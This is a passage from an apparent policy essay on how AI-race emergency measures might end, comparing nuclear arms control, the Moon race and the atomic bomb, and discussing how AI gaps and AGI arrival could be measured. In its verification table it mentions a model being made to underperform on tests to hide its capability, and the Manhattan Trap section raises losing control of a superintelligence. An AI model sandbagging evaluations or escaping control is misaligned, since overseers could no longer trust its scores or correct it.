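Even a detailed, binding version of this agreement would remove the justification for very few of the measures based on the race. It concerns how armies use AI, so both countries could honour it while building the most powerful systems they could. Bessent said that the competition would not affect the agreement and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The new American rule against remote use of advanced chips took effect on the day the presidents met. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

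Trump went further on November 20, when he told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He had long argued that regulation would slow American companies and help China, but that argument is much weaker if China accepts the same rules. Joint guardrails could therefore weaken the case for some acceleration measures, even without a cap on what either country builds. It is too early to rely on this, because Trump had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in Shenzhen that same week.

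Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told reporters before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for November 27, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

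## Verified parity as the endpoint: nuclear arsenals and AI capabilities

A race might also end without a cap on the technology, once each side can confirm that neither is ahead, a condition called verified parity. A government that suspended ordinary rules for fear of falling behind would then know that it had not fallen behind. The best precedent is from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted rough equality in long-range nuclear missiles and each could check the other's count.

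### How the superpowers came to accept equality

In the early 1960s the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. It stopped adding launchers in 1967 because its planners believed that enough missiles would survive a Soviet attack to destroy the Soviet Union, and that more would add little. The Soviet Union kept building and soon overtook the United States. Richard Nixon campaigned for president in 1968 on restoring clear superiority, but after taking office he spoke of "sufficiency" instead.

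The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. On May 26, 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements, later known as SALT I. One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

| Weapons in 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
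| Launchers on submarines (maximum, if older missiles were retired) | 710 | 950 |
| Long-range bombers (not limited) | About 450 | About 150 |

The two arsenals were only roughly equal. The Soviet Union had more launchers, and the United States had more bombers and more than twice as many warheads. Many senators disliked the unequal launcher totals, and Congress asked that any later treaty not leave the United States with lower limits. In 1974 the two governments agreed in outline to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers.

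The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 amendment cut this to one site. A country that could stop most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty kept both countries vulnerable to retaliation, so neither had much to fear from a small difference in missile numbers.

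Under both agreements, each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other sensors, called "national technical means", and could not send inspectors into the other country. Both sides promised not to interfere with these sensors or hide launchers from them. This method worked well for launchers because a missile silo was a large hole in the ground that took months to build, and new missile submarines came out of a few known shipyards.

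Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried. In 1970 the United States began deploying a missile with three warheads, each of which could hit a different target. A ban on such missiles would probably have required inspections, which the Soviet Union refused, and the Americans were reluctant to give up a technology in which they led. The 550 silos that eventually held the new missile could launch 1,650 warheads instead of 550, with no change in the number of launchers. The Soviet Union deployed its own version a few years later. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, as competition moved to warheads, which nobody had limited, much as it had moved to cruisers after 1922.

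### From SALT to New START's expiry

Verification took almost two decades to catch up. START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, let inspectors check warheads on site. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

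Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, while the treaty was still in force, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. American officials could no longer be sure whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. The American government said in its 2024 compliance report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number.

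New START expired on February 5, 2026, although neither the United States nor Russia had pulled clearly ahead. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that they had already used the five-year extension the treaty allowed. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but that his government never replied. When asked on the day of expiry whether there was an interim arrangement, his press secretary said "Not to my knowledge" (TWZ, 2026). *After New START* (2026) points out that the two countries now have no binding limits on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since the early 1970s.

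Only talks and statements have followed. In October Trump said that the United States was negotiating with Russia and China over their arsenals, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, the Kremlin's spokesman said the same month that talks urgently needed to resume, which suggests that little was happening. After the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Blinova (2026) reported for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, that they had agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which does not limit anyone's weapons.

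China is the main obstacle to a new agreement. An American official told RFE/RL that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense in 2026. China replies that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Parity is also harder to define among three countries. If each had 1,550 warheads, each would face a combined 3,100 from the other two, and any country that built enough to match that total would have twice as many as either of them. The United States had already left the ABM Treaty in 2002, largely because it wanted defences against countries other than Russia.

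### What would be counted for AI

A launcher was easy to count and hard to hide, and it mattered militarily. Nothing in AI has all of these advantages.

| What could be counted | Who could check it | How a country could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Inspectors, satellites, chipmakers with sales records | Smuggle chips or rent computers abroad |
| Model scores | Government institutes and independent testers | Keep the best model unreleased, or have it underperform |
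| Deployment | Market researchers, auditors of company accounts | Run private copies or use the models in secret agencies |
| Military use | Mostly intelligence agencies | Change the software in a weapon that looks the same |

Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to nuclear missile launchers, and inspectors could check it in the ways proposed for a treaty on training limits. But it is a poor guide to who is ahead. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese companies also rent computers elsewhere in Asia. A count of chips inside China would therefore miss some of the computing power they use.

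Model scores are closer to what governments worry about, but a country can be nearly level overall and still far behind in one field. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models on general tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On a set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20.

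The testers could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. An unreleased model is even harder to evaluate, since outsiders cannot test it at all without the developer's help.

Measuring deployment gives yet another result. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Chinese developers publish most of their best models for anyone to download, and a company that runs its own copy doesn't have to tell anyone. Revenue therefore understates how widely people use Chinese AI.

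Military use matters most to many governments and is the hardest to verify. Before the Shenzhen summit, Russia, China and the United States were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. Satellite photographs of a missile silo can't show whether software advises the officers inside.

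### Estimates of the American lead

The most widely used estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch measures the gap on a given day as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Finke uses the same figure of about seven months in his analysis of how an AI treaty might end.

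The American government's estimate is slightly higher. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind. CAISI used a statistical method from school testing, in which harder questions reveal more about abler students, and some of its tests were not public. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind.

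CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and its duties include advancing American leadership in AI, according to its page on an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek. Beijing would be unlikely to accept CAISI's figure as official, and Washington would be even less likely to accept DeepSeek's.

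Estimates for open models, which anyone can download, also vary. The British institute put them four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January, but also an average score gap of eight points. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, a gap of eight points equals more than six months of progress. The lag in months therefore depends on whether one compares dates or scores.

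Some sources give percentages instead. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent, "the lowest on record", which can be true only if it used a different measure from Stanford's. Percentages sound smaller than months, and they mean little on an index like Epoch's because the scale has no natural zero. When Kimi K3 came out, it scored 5 points below the leading American model, a gap of 3 percent on that scale but more than four months by Epoch's method.

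The most recent estimates are similar to Epoch's. In late November Ahmed reported a lag of six to seven months and warned that it might grow to nine. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also gives six to seven months, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not follow American work. If this is right, a gap of several months may be fairly stable, because a follower finds it harder to learn from the leader as the gap narrows. The two countries might then never reach parity, even though the gap was not growing.

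### A three-month rule

Suppose Congress passed a law that ended a set of AI-race measures once the gap had been under three months at four quarterly readings in a row. This condition is much more precise than "dominance", and anyone could follow the readings.

The law would need a way to turn scores into months. The highest score on Epoch's index has risen by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, although Epoch AI's latest calculation gives 14. At 15 points a year,

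gap in months = gap in points ÷ 1.25.

A seven-month gap is then about 9 points and a three-month gap about 4. China would have to narrow the gap by roughly 5 points and stay within about 4 points for at least nine months, the time from the first reading to the fourth.

One point equals 0.8 months, so a gap of 3.5 points, or 2.8 months, would pass, and a gap of 4.5 points, or 3.6 months, would fail. Epoch's scores can change by more than that one-point difference when it re-estimates them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 9.4 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 in Epoch's data from around the end of 2025, but 6.6 points ahead in the September 2026 data. The gap shrank from 7.5 months to 5.3 although nobody had improved either model.

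One new model can change the measured gap even more. By Epoch's method and its September data, China was 7.1 months behind on July 15, 2026. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the gap fell to 4.4 months. If Kimi K3 had scored 0.3 points higher, it would have been within a point of a newer American model, and the gap would have been 2.8 months. Epoch's 90 percent range for Kimi K3's score is about 5 points wide, which is far too wide to detect a difference of 0.3 and wider than the gap the law would allow.

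The same data show what four quarterly readings would have been.

| Date of reading | Best Chinese model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 5.5 |
| December 31, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.7 |
| March 31, 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 4.4 |
| June 30, 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.6 |

All four would have failed. But the March reading would have shown a gap of 7.7 months if it had been taken a day earlier, because Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus on the day of the reading. Developers would soon learn to time their releases. By this method the gap also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so it grew from 4.4 months after Kimi K3's release to 5.9 months by September 1.

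Better statistics would help. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 recommends fitting smooth lines to both countries' results and comparing the lines, since companies release models at irregular intervals. A law could also use the average of several indexes. Requiring four readings in a row already protects against a single lucky model, but it makes the emergency measures hard to end. If the gap had closed enough to give each reading an 80 percent chance of passing, and the readings were independent, all four would pass only 41 percent of the time.

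Someone would still have to choose the tests and decide when to replace them. An official who wanted to keep the measures could often find a defensible reason to use the less favourable index.

### When equality means failure

Even a perfect measurement would not help if the government did not want parity, and the United States aims to lead. To officials with that aim, a Chinese model three months behind would show that the restrictions had been too weak, and they would want to extend them. The rule would lift chip controls just when their supporters thought the controls were most necessary.

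Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of an American lead of six to 12 months, and that the release of Kimi K3 had "reset the AI race overnight". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that because the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts".

A larger lead might not satisfy them either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concluded from current policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he has also argued for keeping the lead over autocracies as large as possible so that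 there is time to slow down.

Qian thinks the problem is partly psychological. American models have led on most general tests for years, yet people keep finding other reasons to believe China is winning, such as its electricity supply, its engineers or its data. Qian argues that most of these advantages matter little without advanced chips. If Qian is right, even a test that showed a large and stable American lead might not end the emergency measures, because officials could say it didn't measure what mattered.

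Parity can therefore end a measure only if the measure's aim was to avoid falling behind. Some measures may have that aim. A country that was behind and relaxed its safety rules to catch up would have reached its goal at parity. China is closer to that position than the United States, although it may want to lead as well. The United States is already ahead, so if it promised only not to fall behind, a defender would have to explain why the measures are still needed. The defender would have to say that the measures keep the country ahead, an argument like the one available to defenders of the border emergency.

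### Could AI rivals deter each other?

The United States had also wanted nuclear superiority, but it gave up that aim because more missiles no longer added much safety. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb an attack and still destroy the other, a lead of a few hundred launchers was of little use. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, asked what strategic superiority meant when arsenals were that large. "What do you do with it?" he said. He later blamed the remark on fatigue, but it described the reasoning behind SALT I well.

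As with nuclear weapons, governments might have less reason to insist on a lead in AI if they could not turn it into victory. China and the United States already have nuclear weapons, so the country with the weaker AI would not be helpless. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country trying to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" and argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain everyone.

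Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, offers a different reason to accept equality. He writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had fallen from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so governments that give up safety rules for speed are trading something lasting for an advantage that soon disappears. His case is weaker than those percentages suggest, because later estimates, which measure the gap in months, have been steadier, and a seven-month lead can last for years if the leader keeps improving.

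Whether deterrence would work depends on how much advantage a small lead gives. A few extra missiles could not disarm a rival with hundreds hidden at sea. A lead of a few months in AI might be just as useless, or it might grow quickly if AI systems were improving themselves, or help the leader find weaknesses in the other side's nuclear forces. The threat of sabotage also requires each government to know what its rival is building, but the same threat would give both governments reasons to hide and guard their laboratories, which could mean more secrecy rules and surveillance at home.

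Nuclear parity was also less settled than this account suggests. By the late 1970s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was moving ahead, and President Reagan began a large build-up in 1981. The Senate never approved the treaty meant to replace the Interim Agreement. But the two countries kept returning to roughly equal limits until 2026, so acceptance of parity survived several changes of government.

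Parity also helped to end one large American programme. In October 1975 the House of Representatives voted to shut down a missile-defence site in North Dakota, the day after it became fully operational. Its hundred interceptors, the most the treaty allowed, could do little against Soviet missiles that now carried several warheads each. The Cold War's emergency measures lasted longer. The emergency Truman declared in 1950 continued for six years after the 1972 agreements. CoCom continued for almost 22 years after them, because the allies had accepted equality in missiles but still wanted to stay ahead in technology.

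## A finish line as the endpoint: the Moon landing, the atomic bomb and transformative AI

Many people expect an AI race to end when somebody wins it. As Arbel and Tokson point out, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 likens the AI race to the space race, which America won. Others use the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, as their model. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a similar programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

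If transformative AI is the finish line of the AI race, its arrival would remove the justification for emergency measures. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The United States reached its goal in the races to build the atomic bomb and land on the Moon, but it scaled back its efforts much more after the Moon landing than after the bomb.

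### The Moon race

On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the end of the decade. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had put the first person into orbit. After that flight, Kennedy asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space programme that promised dramatic results and that the United States could win. Wernher von Braun, the government's leading rocket engineer, favoured a Moon landing because it needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so they would lose most of their head start.

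Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing was an unusually good end condition because it was a single event that anyone with a television could check. Checking it also didn't require knowing what the Soviet Union was doing, which mattered because the Soviet government hid its lunar programme and denied for two decades that it had been racing.

American astronauts landed on July 20, 1969. By then NASA, the American space agency, had been shrinking for three years.

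| Financial year | NASA's share of federal spending |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.9% |
| 1963 | 2.3% |
| 1966 | 4.4% |
| 1969 | 2.3% |
| 1972 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 1.0% |

The government's financial year then ended on June 30, so the 1969 figure covers only spending before the landing. About three-fifths of the decline between 1966 and 1975 had happened by then. NASA had finished building most of its launch pads and test stands, and the Vietnam War and Johnson's social programmes were competing for money. The finish line probably contributed to the decline too, because planners could work out how many rockets they would need to reach it. In 1968 NASA decided to build no more than the 15 giant Saturn V rockets it had already ordered.

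After the landing, NASA cancelled three planned missions, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. President Nixon declined to set an equally ambitious new goal and said that space had to compete with other national priorities. NASA survived and now receives less than half of one percent of federal spending.

The Moon race is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it depended on government funding and used no emergency powers. Congress has to approve billions of dollars every year to keep a space programme going, but a president can keep an emergency power for decades while spending almost nothing.

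### The German bomb

Refugee physicists urged the British and American governments to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and consumed 0.4 percent of American economic output, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

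The US Army sent an intelligence mission, Alsos, to find out how far Germany had got towards an atomic bomb. In late 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read a German physicist's papers in newly liberated Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. The German army had given up hope of a wartime bomb in 1942, so the Manhattan Project had no competitor for most of its existence.

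Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, concluded that his reason for being there was gone. He left on Christmas Eve 1944 and is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he recalled that he had to keep his reasons from his colleagues, and that the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He wrote that many of those who stayed wanted to see whether their calculations were right, some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

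The project's leaders also had Japan in mind. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. Work continued without interruption after Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test.

Building the bomb did not end the controls either. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme from the army to a civilian commission but made much of its secrecy permanent. Under it, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it until the government decides otherwise. Congress even stopped the sharing of atomic information with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

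The Moon and atomic bomb races differed partly in how their organisers had defined the end. Kennedy promised to stop competing once Americans had publicly landed on the Moon. The bomb project was driven by fear that Germany might secretly build one. Only a few people with access to intelligence could learn that it had not, and none of them had promised to stop.

The Moon landing and the atomic bomb also differed in how much reason the winner had to continue. A second Moon landing added little to the first, while a country with one atomic bomb had good military reasons to want more and to keep others from getting any. AI is much closer to the bomb in this respect, because a government that won a race to advanced AI would want to keep using and improving it.

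The German case also raises the possibility that the rival is not racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Even if American spies confirmed this, I doubt that officials would stop, because they would still have valuable systems under construction and other adversaries to cite, much as the Manhattan Project's leaders could cite Japan.

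### If one country wins outright

The strongest case for a real finish line rests on recursive self-improvement. AI systems already help write the software for their successors, and this speed-up could spread to the design and manufacture of chips. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" unless governments agree to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half saw at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

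A small lead would then matter much more than it does now. At ten times the present pace, a country seven months ahead would have

7 × 10 = 70 months,

or almost six years, of progress that its rival lacked. The follower would still reach the same point seven months later if nothing stopped it. So the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage only if it could use those months to prevent its rival from catching up.

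Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for advanced AI to let one country force others to submit. It would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since other countries could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities doesn't have to submit. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might defeat deterrence by making the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, by finding every mobile missile launcher, or by designing a missile defence that worked.

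James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that a country could count on destroying a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect them from computer networks. A leader would have to be nearly certain of success, since even one surviving missile could destroy a city.

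Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. Under the usual scaling laws, each roughly equal gain in performance takes much more computing power than the one before. Rivals would also start catching up once their own systems began improving themselves, and China might have the electricity to do so quickly. Arbel and Tokson overstate that advantage when they write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. China added about a third of the American total, which was still far more than the United States added that year.

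The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but it did not turn that monopoly into lasting control. However, it had a few dozen bombs or fewer for most of that time, and a superintelligence could presumably be put to use much faster.

Suppose Fearon, Arbel and Tokson are wrong and one country does win. Its acceleration measures would immediately lose their justification, because a country that nobody can catch doesn't need to suspend safety rules to stay ahead. Its other measures might become more important, because a follower could still build the same technology months later. The winner would have to keep denying it chips and expertise. It would also have to guard its own laboratories against spies and defectors, as the United States did after 1945. Winning could therefore give its government a new reason for secrecy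 and surveillance, which would last as long as its monopoly.

One of the three warnings in *The Manhattan Trap* concerns whether those powers would ever be given up. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence can overpower a great military, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished, and the project's owners have reason to fear losing control of the superintelligence. The third warning is that the people who did control it would have unprecedented power at home as well as abroad. Katzke and Futerman consider this "likely incompatible with democratic checks and balances", and think a race makes it worse because the project would have to move quickly and in secret.

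This last warning matters most for repeal. A president normally needs soldiers, police and civil servants to carry out orders, and they can refuse. If machines could do their work, Congress, the courts and voters would all be less able to make a president give up emergency powers. The winner of this race would decide for itself when the emergency was over, whereas Rossiter's Roman dictator had to leave office after six months.

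Advocates of racing can reply that a rival's victory would be worse, and that a democracy could write safeguards into its project from the start, for instance by dividing control among several institutions. The reply has some force, because Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on superintelligence giving someone a decisive advantage, and they do not claim that it will. If the advantage is only modest, the danger at home shrinks too. But in that case no one wins the race, so there is no finish line at which the emergency measures would end.

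Some advocates do not describe an ending. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that democracies with superior AI might achieve an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed. But American presidents did not give up their emergency authority over exports after 1991, and keeping such a lead permanently would take constant effort.

### If rivals deter each other

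Several countries might instead approach superintelligence at about the same time, with none able to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter any bid for sole control. To keep this arrangement stable, they recommend that governments agree which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

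An all-out national project would become dangerous under these conditions, so a government would have reason to drop measures that looked like part of one. But the same authors want countries to keep competing in other ways, such as making AI chips at home and adopting AI weapons. Governments could still use much of the case for acceleration measures by arguing that they keep the country competitive.

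Denial measures would probably survive too, but with a different target. Hendrycks and colleagues think all the major powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. They propose that governments track advanced chips much as they track uranium, using location features built into the chips, reports of suspicious shipments and proof that owners have destroyed old chips. AI companies would also have to guard against disloyal staff who might leak a model. A government that adopted all this would have more control measures than the United States has today and no date for ending them, because the threat of terrorism has no definite end. American export controls similarly changed targets after the Cold War.

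Fearon gives a better reason to relax. If nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, a country that lost the race would lose money and influence but keep its independence. A government that believed this would find it hard to call its rival's progress an emergency. Fearon sees a greater danger in small groups that could use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and that danger would be a stronger reason for controls at home than for restrictions on China.

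Governments may not believe him. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, which published the collection with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, stresses that leaders act on what they think AI can do. Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, fear that a rival is nearly able to launch one could keep emergency measures in place or start a war.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor, comes closest to treating AGI's arrival as the end of the danger. She thinks the riskiest time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other has. A faster and more open race might be safer on her view, because it would shorten that period and replace guesses with shared knowledge. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, replies in the same collection that speed is itself the problem, since companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on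 safety. Kreps's argument also depends on both sides being able to tell that AGI has arrived. If one side hid it, or they disagreed about what counted as AGI, the ambiguous period would continue.

### If AI spreads gradually

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, do not expect transformative AI to arrive at a single moment. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. A laboratory can make a breakthrough in a day, but a hospital may need years to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work decades later.

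In "AGI is not a milestone" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Once the bomb had exploded, nobody could doubt that it worked, and its military importance was immediate. They think no level of AI capability would be as unmistakable or have such sudden effects.

AI might, however, speed up its own adoption. A factory had to wait for human engineers to redesign it, while capable AI agents could do some of the redesigning, and a government at war could order its forces to use a new system long before a hospital would accept one. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that laws, liability and physical equipment would still slow adoption. That may be true of hospitals but not of armies, and military use is the part of the race that governments care about most. Katzke and Futerman accept a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's point. They write that if AI spread through economies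 as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

If the transition is gradual, many AI-race measures would have been poorly justified from the start. A few months' lead in the best models matters little if businesses need twenty years to use them well. Suspending a safety rule to save those months, or restricting exports merely to delay China by as long, would make little sense. The country with the best schools, managers and electricity grid might gain more than the one with the best laboratory.

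Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, officials would still have no set day on which to admit it. Someone who adopted a measure because transformative AI seemed three years away could say the same three years later, since nothing would have happened to prove otherwise. A government could also replace the race to invent AI with a race to adopt it. Legislators who suspect that Narayanan and Kapoor are right would therefore do better to rely on a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a fixed date even if nothing has happened.

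### Who could certify arrival

A law that ended race measures when AGI arrived would need someone to certify that it had arrived. In September 2026 several people announced that AGI had arrived or was arriving, but nobody had the authority to decide whether they were right.

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed AGI had been reached and welcomed his audience to "the AGI era". But he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he expected people to look back in a couple of years and conclude that AGI was created "about this time". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls this a historical claim and notes that OpenAI did not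 officially declare it had built AGI.

Three days later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, declared that AGI had arrived. Brockman agreed that the AGI era was beginning, "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). His wording may fairly describe a gradual change, but it would be useless in a statute, which has to take effect on a particular day.

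Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, complained that Huang had given no definition or evidence. He called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus and Brundage had earlier drawn up ten criteria for AGI, and Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two. Some of the criteria can be judged fairly objectively, such as translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, but others depend on taste, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

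The best independent evidence came from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems can learn unfamiliar tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into new environments and compares its efficiency in solving them with that of people. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, which treats all models alike, and 99.9 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. With the adapted software, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels.

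Both scores can be correct because they measure different things. The standard software is better for comparing models, and the adapted version better shows what Astra can do in favourable conditions. But if a law had set the threshold at 90 percent, whether it took effect would have depended on which software it specified. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation also revised five of its measurements after the launch. Such corrections can improve a test, but they would cause a legal dispute if emergency powers depended on the result.

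ARC Prize, the organisation best placed to certify that AGI has been reached, said that a near-perfect score on its test does not prove a system is AGI. The test's environments have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Companies have tried to solve this problem in private contracts, where large sums can depend on whether AGI has been achieved. An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Congress could create a similar panel, but it would need a definition written in advance and access to unreleased systems, and it could easily examine only American ones. It could not certify that a Chinese laboratory had secretly reached AGI, which is the outcome American officials fear most.

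Everyone in a position to judge whether AGI has arrived also has an interest in the answer. OpenAI sells the model, and Nvidia sold the chips that trained it. Officials with emergency powers might deny AGI's arrival to keep those powers, or announce it early to claim a victory. A panel would be safer, but the president would probably want to appoint its members.

### The "era of Super Intelligence"

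On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that sounded like an announcement that superintelligence had arrived. In *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), he wrote that the latest systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence", and told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Hindustan Times reproduces the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

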